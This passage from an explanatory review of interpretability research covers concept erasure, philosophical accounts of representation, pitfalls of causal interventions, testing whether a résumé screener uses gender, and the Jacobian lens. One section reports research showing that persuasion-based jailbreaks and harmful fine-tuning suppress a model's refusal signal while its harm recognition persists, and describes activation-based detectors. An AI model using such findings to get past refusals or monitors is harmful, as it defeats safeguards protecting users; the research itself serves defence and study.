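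Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to produce an erased version of each activation and another to rebuild the original from the erased version plus the concept's value. If the rebuilding is perfect, the erased version has lost nothing except the concept. They prove that erasure is complete if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased version is exactly independent of the concept. Training may not achieve either condition, and they also assume that the rest of the content is independent of the concept. If gender is correlated with profession, no method can remove everything that reveals gender and keep everything about profession. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) instead offers a perfect eraser for activations that take a finite number of values and have a known distribution. That distribution may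 be hard to estimate from limited data.

An attacker's failure to recover a concept does not prove that the concept has been removed. Belrose and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, an activation could hold the information in an encrypted form that no practical method could decode.

### How erasure can introduce a dependence

Correlation between a concept and the task causes another problem, which He, Li and colleagues studied in chest X-rays. A hospital might want to share activations so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but without revealing which patients have a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. In the study's data, 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one.

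An ideal score would be 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, with or without a tube. It would average 0.88 for images with tubes and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE requires these averages to be equal, and one way to equalize them is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every image with a tube. A collapsed lung would then score 0.23 with a tube and 1 without, so the corrected score would depend on the tube as well as the lungs.

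He, Li and colleagues proved that linear scores cannot avoid this conflict. If the task and the attribute are correlated, a linear score that gives the two diagnoses different averages cannot also have equal averages across the attribute both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis. After they applied LEACE to real X-ray activations, a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The drop was larger for treated cases, whose AUROC against images with neither condition fell from 0.949 to 0.614, compared with 0.886 to 0.808 for untreated cases. A small nonlinear network's AUROC on the main task fell by only 0.021, which also means that the information LEACE hid from linear classifiers was still available to others.

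They then tried equalising the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. This raised the linear classifier's AUROC to 0.865 and left about as much information about tubes within each diagnosis. However, the activations still contain whatever information the diagnosis itself gives about tubes. For correlated concepts, this seems a better target than complete removal, but it gives up the simple assurance that a classifier cannot use information that is no longer there.

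### Decisions that need the concept

Erasing a concept, even perfectly, would be the wrong approach when some decisions should depend on it, as Fel and colleagues point out about refusing harmful requests.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that recognising harm and refusing are distinct inside language models. They compared activations at the last token of a user's instruction with those at the last token of the full prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At each position, they located the centre of the activations for harmful requests the model refused and the centre for harmless requests it accepted, then checked which centre the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the harmful centre at the end of the instruction, but closer to the accepted centre at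 the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

To test influence, Zhao and colleagues pushed activations for harmless requests along the direction from harmless to harmful, and the models began to refuse the requests. Pushing along a separate refusal direction also caused refusals, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the models had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

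The change to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence, because a tendency to refuse would not produce it on its own. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may directly elicit words associated with refusal. If so, the direction might make "No" more likely even if it had also changed the model's assessment of harm.

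Some jailbreaks, or prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Training models to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues used that signal to build a detector. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Erasing the harmfulness signal would disable this detector and remove the basis for refusing. *HARC* (2026) instead describes training that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely together, so that recognizing harm is more likely to lead to refusal.

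The case against removal is less obvious for race, since most decisions should not depend on it. But in *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that a weaker representation of race can accompany more biased answers. They compared versions of Llama 3 before and after alignment, the training intended to make a model helpful and harmless. Some prompts asked outright whether the model agreed with a stereotype. Others asked it to match words such as "wallet" and "revolver" with "black" and "white", without saying whether those two meant races or colours.

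In the version with 70 billion weights, alignment reduced agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on the matching task, the share of answers linking "black" to the negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (random matching would give 50%). When the researchers copied activations for "black" and "white" from the matching prompts into a question about what a word referred to, the smaller aligned model leaned towards the colour meaning over the racial one, while its unaligned counterpart treated the two about equally. They suggest that the aligned model's safeguards did not take effect because it did not represent the words as racial.

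They tested this by replacing the smaller aligned model's activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white." Biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model to read the words as races reduced biased matches to 42.4% and also made the model agree less with openly stated stereotypes. This is fairly strong evidence that restoring the racial meaning can reduce biased answers. However, the training examples also mentioned unequal treatment at work, so they may have taught the model more than the words' meaning.

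In the matching task, adding a prefix that made clear the words were colours left the rate almost unchanged, at 93.6%. A model may connect the colour black with guilt or weapons for reasons that have little to do with its assumptions about Black people, though a reader could still take the answer as racial. Sun and colleagues also studied only one family of models and one pair of words, and did not erase race from those models. Their result gives engineers a reason to check whether any safeguard depends on recognising race before they try to erase information about race, but it doesn't show that erasure would increase bias.

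## The view that an unused state is not a representation

Both views so far assume that information a network stores but does not use can still be a representation. Some philosophers reject this. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use "representation" for an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system, and so to drive appropriate behaviour. They contrast this with the looser machine-learning habit of calling any intermediate activation a representation.

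The strictest version of this view holds that a state must influence behaviour to represent anything, which makes a fully masked representation a contradiction. Suppose someone can work out an applicant's gender from a résumé screener's activations, but none of the screener's outputs depends on it. On this view, the screener doesn't represent gender, and its activations merely correlate with it.

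### Why use might matter

Almost everything carries information about something, which is one reason to require that a representation be used. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it. For Yetman, the map represents the streets and not the ink because a driver's behaviour depends on the streets it shows and has nothing to do with the ink supply.

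The information a state carries also doesn't determine what the state is about. Some cells in the visual cortex respond when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. Baker and colleagues point out that such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, all at once. Shea (2018) holds in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that what a state is about must depend partly on the behaviour that results from it.

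Finally, correlation alone can't explain how a representation can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a crude theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. If a small fox sometimes triggers the state that cats usually trigger, the theory implies that the state means "a cat or a small fox", so its response to the fox isn't an error. On teleological theories, the state's function is to detect cats, so its response to the fox is an error.

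### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers use the word "representation", and deliberately don't rank them. At the level of information, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the level of usability, the information must also matter to the system's goals or be encoded so that a plausible reader could extract it. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to do a lot of processing before a linear probe could read it. At the level of use, the state must affect what the system does.

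Their example is a person who watches a field of moving dots and judges which way it is drifting overall. Parts of the nervous system carry information about the directions of single dots and clusters of dots. These states could all help with the judgement, so they are all representations at the level of usability. But perhaps only some of them contribute to it, and at the level of use only those represent the motion. Experimenters can look for those states by interfering with brain activity. Doing this in an area called MT changes monkeys' decisions in similar tasks, which is a large part of the case that MT represents motion.

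Researchers have not settled on one usage of "representation". When Baker and colleagues polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference, the answers ranged across all three levels. Some visitors thought about representation at a more demanding level than they used in their published work, and none did the reverse.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing "represented" information, which a reader could decode from a state, from "computationally implicated" information, which later computations actually decode. They mention a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Hu and colleagues care about use, but they would still call the unused signals represented, so a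 fully masked representation is not a contradiction in their vocabulary.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the use-based idea into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform a stated task.
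- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

A successful probe is enough to establish information. To test for use, a researcher alters the activation so that probes become less certain about the property. If z is the activation, a(z) is the altered version, and g is a probe that gives a probability for each possible value of the property, then the alteration must satisfy

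H(g(a(z))) > H(g(z))

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a probe gives a word a 90% chance of being a noun and 10% of being a verb, the entropy is 0.47 bits. An alteration that leaves the probe at 50% for each raises it to 1 bit. The condition must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the readout, since nobody knows exactly how the readout extracts the information. Probes for other properties should hardly change. If the network then does worse at the task, it was using the information.

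To test for misrepresentation, a researcher instead moves the activation towards the truth. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher alters the activations until the probes favour "noun". If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the activations had misrepresented the word.

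Harding's test for use is narrower than reliance because deleting the information must make the network's performance worse, not just change it. Suppose a hiring screener marks women down, and the employer judges it by how well the people it picks do the job. Deleting the screener's information about gender might improve its picks. By Harding's test, the screener would then not count as using gender, even though it was discriminating against women.

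Yetman's account handles this case better. It requires that the state carries information about something, that the system can exploit that information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and that the state plays a causal part in the behaviour. The behaviour need not be successful. A driver who consistently holds the map the wrong way round will get lost, but still has a map. Yetman's standard is more useful for masking because what matters there is whether gender changes the score.

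The contradiction depends on the premise that a state must be used to count as a representation, and neither Harding nor Yetman quite asserts this. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and says they are not necessary and sufficient conditions. Yetman argues that the four conditions are together sufficient for representation but stays neutral on whether they are necessary. It is hard to see how Yetman can stay neutral, though, since the argument about the ink works only if representation requires some kind of use.

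### Use by what, and for what?

Harding ties representation to a task. A screener that also writes rejection letters might use gender to choose between "Mr" and "Ms" but ignore it when scoring applicants. On Harding's account, it would represent gender for the letters but not for the scores. Yetman objects that this loses some of the point of talking about representation, because a map of Toronto helps explain how someone can travel between any two places in the city, not just how they made one trip. Yetman would say that the screener represents gender but doesn't use it for scoring. On either account, the employer can have a screener that scores applicants without using gender.

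Whether the use has to affect an output is less clear. Baker and colleagues describe neurons that hold something in working memory that the person never needs. These neurons have no visible effect on behaviour, but one can still say that the memory system uses them. By the same standard, one layer of a screener might read gender from an earlier layer and calculate something from it that no output depends on. The screener would then use gender, and so represent it, without letting it influence any decision. The contradiction therefore arises only if "use" means influence on the outputs.

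A definition that counts internal use may include too much, however. Every block in a transformer takes in the residual stream, so nearly anything in the stream enters some calculation and would count as used. To narrow the definition, someone would have to say which parts of the network are separate systems and what task each performs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this notion of use depends on such assumptions.

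They also consider users outside the system. If an engineer with a probe counted as a user, decoding a concept would be enough to make it used, and the strict view would no longer exclude it. Other cases are more convincing. A baby's distress represents the baby's own condition, but in the system of baby and parent it also represents a need for help. Similarly, a company might attach a monitor that reads signs of harm from a chatbot's activations and blocks its answer. Even if those signs didn't influence the chatbot's own decisions, the combined system of chatbot and monitor would be using them.

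### States that are idle for now

A network may use a state on some inputs and not on others. Yetman discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without being given the rules. A linear probe can recover whether each square is empty or holds the player's or the opponent's piece. When researchers edited the activations to flip a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Late in a game, however, the network often computes its next move before it computes the board position, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. It would be odd to conclude that Othello-GPT stops representing the board towards the end of each game.

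Theories based on function can explain why an idle state might still count as a representation. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has that function, because natural selection favoured it for secreting melatonin. Some philosophers extend this idea to learning. If training shaped a screener's representation of gender because it helped with predictions, the state might keep its function after someone masked it. But an emu's wings no longer have the function of flight, and on some theories only recent selection counts. Similarly, a state might stop being a representation if it stayed masked through a lot of further training. Information that never helped with predictions, such as the randomly inserted letters that Ravichander and colleagues could still detect, would never have had a function.

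*Representation and unexploited content* argues that any adequate theory must allow a representation to have content that its system is currently unable to exploit, and that teleological theories cannot allow this. For example, a walker might follow the paths on a map without ever having learned to read contour lines. The map still shows the height of the hills, and learning to read it wouldn't change what it shows. The example is persuasive partly because mapmakers and other walkers already use contour lines, whereas no such convention gives meaning to a network's activations.

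Learning creates a similar difficulty for the strict view. Baker and colleagues describe someone who memorises a foreign phrase by its sound and only later learns what it means. The stored phrase does little at first, but it helps explain what the person can do later. The Pythia model likewise encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before it could choose the right verb.

*The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* reports the philosopher Robert Cummins's objection that theories of representation based on use make scientific explanations vacuous. Roughly, if a state counts as representing gender because of what the network does with it, then citing the representation does little to explain what the network does.

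### Whether a probe shows that information is usable

If a representation only has to be usable, researchers need a way to tell which information is usable, and they normally use a small linear probe. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but a clever person's success doesn't show that everyone can follow them. Harding adds that probes can be used both to locate information in a network and to stand in for the readout. A probe that is good at locating information may extract it differently than the readout does.

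A probe's success can also reflect the examples it was trained on. Yetman describes probes that separated true statements from false ones in an early LLaMA model but did much worse, sometimes worse than chance, on negated versions of the statements. The probes had probably detected something that was only correlated with truth in the original examples. Yetman replies that the activations still carried information about truth, if only indirectly.

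The comparison with the child suggests only that a network of this kind could learn to use the information, not that it can use it now. A linear screener with w·v = 0, for instance, cannot use gender with its present weights. Yetman's second condition is that the system can exploit the information, but it doesn't specify whether "can" includes what the system could do after more training. If it does, a fully masked concept meets the condition; otherwise, it fails.

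Baker and colleagues' usability level is more permissive, because the reader of the information can be hypothetical. But they note that information may not count as usable if it has no route to the rest of the system. That could exclude the object patches in the counting network's final layers, because information in them cannot reach the network's answer.

### What follows for masking

Applied to the résumé screener, the two standards give different results:

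| Where gender information goes | Represented if it must be usable? | Represented if it must affect an output? |
|---|---|---|
| It affects the letters but not the scores | Yes | Yes |
| A later layer reads it, but no output depends on it | Yes | No |
| Nothing in the network reads it, but a linear probe could | Yes, if the reader can be hypothetical | No |
| Only a complicated decoder could recover it, and no output depends on it | Probably not | No |

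Under the strict standard, an employer can mask gender from the scores only if gender still affects something else, but under the usability standard, the employer can mask it from everything, as in the second and third rows.

Under the strict standard, idle information is not a representation, but one can still ask whether information about gender can stay in the network while no score depends on it. The answer depends on the network's weights and inputs, which are the same however "representation" is defined.

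The more helpful standard depends on why someone wants to keep the information. A company that wants a chatbot to refuse harmful requests needs the chatbot to use what it encodes about harm, so a successful probe shouldn't reassure the company. An employer worried that a retrained screener might start using gender again has reason to care about gender information that the screener could use but currently doesn't.

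## Whether a test can show that nothing reads the information

The weights alone can sometimes show whether anything reads a piece of information. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, each MLP block computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then uses fixed weights to turn them into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. This step discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so information held only in those dimensions cannot affect the output. There is no such guarantee for the residual stream itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked GPT-2's stream after layer 8 and found no direction that all the later attention components ignore.

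To test whether a network uses information in the residual stream, researchers have to intervene on that information and watch the output. The results can mislead them, because the output may stay the same even though the network relies on the concept, or change because the intervention itself created an influence.

### A second copy

Suppose a résumé screener stores an applicant's gender twice, so that its activation is (g, g), with g equal to 1 for men and −1 for women. The readout computes the score from the first number alone, so the score depends only on gender. A probe can predict gender equally well from either number, and may put all its weight on the second. If it does, an engineer who flips the sign of that number will turn (1, 1) into (1, −1) without changing the score, and may wrongly conclude that the screener ignores gender.

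Tucker, Eisape and colleagues described this problem in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) and proposed a remedy called the dropout probe. While training the probe, they set a different random selection of the activation's numbers to zero for each batch of examples. A probe that depended on one copy would fail whenever that copy was missing, so the probe learns to use both. They then adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe gave the output they wanted, which changed both copies because the probe responds to both.

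They also found signs that BERT stores information more than once. They estimated how much its activation for a word reveals about the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half of the activation carried 2.2 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and the second half 2.6, but the whole carried only 2.7. If the halves had held separate information, the total would have been 4.8.

The main test used ambiguous questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Tucker and colleagues took a version of BERT trained to answer questions, altered its activations to favour one grammatical reading or the other, and checked whether its answers changed to match. Earlier work with ordinary probes had found no sign that this model used grammar. Alterations guided by ordinary probes again had small or noisy effects on the answers, while those guided by dropout probes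 had much larger effects, even though dropout probes were somewhat worse at predicting grammar.

The same method detected no use of grammar in two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But both models answered "yes" to every sentence pair in the main test, whatever its grammar, so the test could hardly have revealed much reliance on grammar.

A dropout probe also searches only the activation it receives, so it would miss a copy of gender in another token's residual stream. Amnesic probing keeps deleting directions until new linear probes fail. It can likewise remove duplicates within one activation, but not a concept encoded only in the product of two numbers in that activation.

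### Components that compensate

Even when researchers delete the right component, later ones may make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They replaced one attention block's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how far the logit, or score, of the model's leading next token fell. For blocks in the middle of the network, changes in later blocks compensated for about 70% of the loss. Some attention blocks contributed more to the leading token's logit than before, and late MLP blocks that normally lower it lowered it less.

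Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, for example, but deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. Compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's contribution.

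Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of self-repair, the model's compensation for a deleted component, to a simple rescaling. Before computing logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Deleting an attention head usually makes that number smaller, so the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits.

Later work suggests that much of the remaining compensation was there all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to different strengths, λ. A value of 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 reverses it. Within that range, a later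 component's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = a + γλ

Here a and γ are constants for that component and type of statement. When γ is negative, the component opposes the signal in the intact model, and its opposition fades as the signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This fits a permanent counterweight better than a backup that switches on after damage. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers selected components linked to words for truth and falsity.

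A silent backup can mask a signal's influence in a way that a counterweight does not. If a screener had a silent backup for its gender signal, deleting the original could leave every score unchanged even though the intact screener had been using it. Suppose instead that one component raises men's scores by 5 and a later one, acting as a counterweight, responds by lowering them by 2. Deleting the first component lowers men's scores by 3, which is how much the pair had favoured men.

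If the counterweight were −5, deleting the first component would leave the score unchanged, and the score would not depend on gender through that pair. But a component would still be reading the gender signal, so the unchanged score would not show that nothing read it. Deleting only the counterweight would raise men's scores by 5, making the screener look biased when the intact version was not.

These three studies tracked what components contributed to an answer, not concepts such as gender. McGrath and colleagues left open whether networks also restore the features that a deleted component would have supplied.

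### Swaps that create an effect

A swap can also make an unread state look important. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and outputs

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x.

The first unit encodes x, but the output gives it no weight. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. The output therefore depends only on the third unit.

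Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and swaps in the value for 5 along the diagonal of the first two units. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For an input of 5, the hidden units are (5, 0, 5), and the first two average 2.5.
2. For an input of 1, the first two average 0.5.
3. Moving along the diagonal changes both units equally, so the swap adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1).
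4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network now behaves as if its input were 5, but this doesn't show that it stores x along the diagonal. Replacing both units completely gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. The diagonal swap changed the output by using a difference in the unread unit to set the idle unit to a value it never normally has.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model was given sentences in which Mary and John went to a store and "John gave a bottle of milk to" someone, and the correct next word was "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping along it changes the output as intended. In one MLP block, swapping along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping all of the block's hidden numbers increased it by 8%. When the researchers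 removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

They found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so the effect was poor evidence of anything the block had learned. The method worked better on the residual stream. Swapping along the trained direction there reversed the preference on average, as did swapping the whole stream. Removing the part of the direction that the relevant later heads ignore made little difference.

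Some of the developers of distributed alignment search disagreed with this diagnosis. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the cases in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the three-unit network depend on the choice of axes. With different axes, the diagonal genuinely carries x. One could also say that the first two units hold two signals that cancel out. This dispute matters less for masking, because replacing both units leaves the output unchanged under either description.

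In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison between part and whole into a general test. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction.

In one small model given film reviews, swapping the final activation along a trained direction moved the output three times as far as swapping the whole activation, so swapping the rest must have moved it back by about twice the effect of the whole swap. The usual objective for training the direction rewards ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of the whole swap, most of the excess disappeared.

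Dropout probes also call for some caution for this reason. Their larger effects may come from reaching copies of the information that ordinary probes missed, but a larger effect is not in itself better evidence of what the model normally does.

### Unrealistic activations

No input could produce the activation (3, 2, 1) in the three-unit network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily interventions create such activations. Suppose a network's activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods produce activations that depart from the network's usual ones. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later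 layers, but others can set off computations that never happen on ordinary inputs.

An altered activation's distance from natural ones can fail to show whether an intervention's success is genuine. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers could tell which interventions succeeded only because of them. In one task, the models chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Two common distance measures picked out the false successes with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance, because the false successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

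Liu and Chen's alternative is to rerun the model while holding each later MLP unit within the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on unusual activity. This test had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, AUROCs fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better in most, but not all, of those cases.

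In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on units outside their normal range. Liu and Chen also ran this check on models with planted pathways, where it flagged 80 to 94% of the false successes that involved out-of-range units but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations. The low figure for unmodified models is therefore evidence only that false successes involving out-of-range units are rare.

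### Maps that can match anything

Nearly all these interventions work along straight directions, and a model may encode gender in a more complicated way. Researchers can train a second, nonlinear network to find the encoding, but a flexible enough network will find one whether or not the model uses it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for a common kind of test. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate steps, then looks for a reversible map that rewrites the network's activations so that each step has its own set of numbers. The researcher swaps one step's numbers between two inputs, converts the result back into an ordinary activation and lets the network finish. If the output always matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap, the network supposedly implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues show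 that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists for any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
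5. The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

The second assumption means that an activation identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. For each combination of inputs the researcher uses, it can return an activation that yields the required answer. The third assumption ensures that such an activation exists. The map may then be doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

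The problem also occurs in practice. Using sentences like the one about Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues found nonlinear maps that matched an algorithm almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps did well only later in training, roughly when the model learned the task. The nonlinear map failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training data.

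Testing on new names was a useful check because the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on unfamiliar inputs. But there is no agreed rule for how flexible a map should be. Someone testing whether a screener ignores gender could miss a nonlinear use of gender if they allow only linear maps, and could find a use in any screener if they allow any map.

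### What a credible test needs

An employer who wants to show that a screening network's interview decisions don't rely on gender should first say which decisions, which kinds of applicant and what size of effect matter. The employer doesn't need to show that nothing in the network reads gender. That would be much harder, because components may read it and cancel out each other's effects.

The employer can begin with pairs of résumés that differ only in gender cues. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if two such résumés line up token by token, swapping a whole layer at every position has exactly the same effect as running the other résumé. The difference between the two résumés' scores is therefore a good benchmark for narrower swaps. If a swap along a trained direction has a much larger effect, the method may be creating that effect. But names and pronouns can carry other associations, and a pair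 that leaves an applicant's college unchanged won't show what the screener infers from the college.

For the narrower swaps, the employer needs several estimates of how the screener encodes gender. These could come from ordinary probes, dropout probes and the average difference between matched résumés, with some fitted to names and others to less obvious cues. If a swap based on one estimate has no effect but a swap based on another does, the first estimate may have missed the copy that the screener uses. The employer should also alter all the known copies together, across layers and token positions, because the screener can still use the others if only one is changed at a time.

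As in amnesic probing, each intervention needs a random control that changes the same number of directions in the same layer by about the same amount. The employer can also run the whole search on a network with random weights, to see whether the method detects use of gender even when the network has learned nothing.

A result of no effect needs a different control, because a weak test will also find no effect. Following Liu and Chen's example, the employer could train a copy of the screener to rely slightly on gender and check that the test detects this reliance. Ideally, the employer would train several copies that use gender in different ways, since a test that detects one may miss another.

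The employer should also check whether the altered activations resemble natural ones and whether any effect remains when later units stay within their normal ranges. The first check matters even when a swap has no effect, because an unrealistic activation could disrupt a computation that would otherwise have used gender.

Finally, the result applies only to résumés and instructions like those in the test. Karvonen and Marks' anti-bias instructions, for example, failed on more realistic prompts. Even within the tested range, a test can miss a small effect. If changing gender altered 1% of interview decisions, a random sample of 300 résumé pairs would still contain no altered decisions about one time in twenty.

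## Which decisions a representation can be masked from

A representation with no effect on one decision may have a large effect on another, so researchers have to specify which decisions a test of this kind covers. For example, in a linear network with two readouts, the weights that score a job applicant can be at right angles to the concept direction for gender, while the weights that choose between "Mr" and "Ms" in a letter to the applicant are not.

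A language model uses the same layers to score an applicant and to write a letter, without a separate readout for each decision. Only the prompt differs. If a representation affects one of these outputs but not the other, something about the task must determine whether later layers use it. The most direct evidence that this happens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026), which edited single concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same edit changed the model's answers to some questions about a text but had almost no effect on other tasks involving that text.

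### The Jacobian lens

To find the concepts, Gurnee and colleagues asked which words the model would become more likely to say, now or later, if an activation changed slightly. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, has three steps:

1. Choose a text, a layer ℓ and a token position t. Calculate how fast each number in the final layer's residual stream changes as each number in layer ℓ's stream at position t changes. Do this for the final stream at position t and at every later position t′. Each resulting table of rates is a Jacobian matrix.
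2. Average these matrices over all the positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
3. Multiply the average by the model's output vocabulary matrix, W, which has one row of output weights for each token.

In symbols, the second step is

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t

where h is the residual stream and E is the average over positions and texts. Each row of W·J(ℓ) is the J-lens vector for one token. If u holds a token's output weights, its vector is v = Jᵀu, in the notation of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to compare language and vision models.

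To read an activation h, a researcher applies the average matrix in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h))

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model usually applies before its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model output.

Averaging over texts separates a general tendency to say a word from effects that depend on a particular text. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. In one text, raising the first by 1 raises the score for "Spanish" by 2, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 3. In another text, the effects are 2 and −3. The J-lens vector is the average, (2, 0), which keeps the effect the texts share and drops the one that varies. An activation of (4, 7) would score 8 for "Spanish".

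An older method, the logit lens, skips the first two steps and applies the output vocabulary directly to a middle layer. This assumes that every layer encodes words the same way the final layer does. The method works fairly well in late layers, but in Claude's earlier layers it often produced meaningless fragments where the J-lens produced relevant words.

### The J-space

A vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap. Taken together, they can usually add up to any activation at all, and it would mean little to say that an activation was made of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as the set of points that can be written as

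c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

where each v is a J-lens vector, no coefficient c is negative, and k is usually at most 25. An activation's J-space part is the nearest such point, and the rest is whatever remains after subtracting it. A search procedure called gradient pursuit finds a good approximation.

The lens gives readable results from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end. In these layers, around 25 vectors are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Most of what the model encodes therefore lies outside the J-space.

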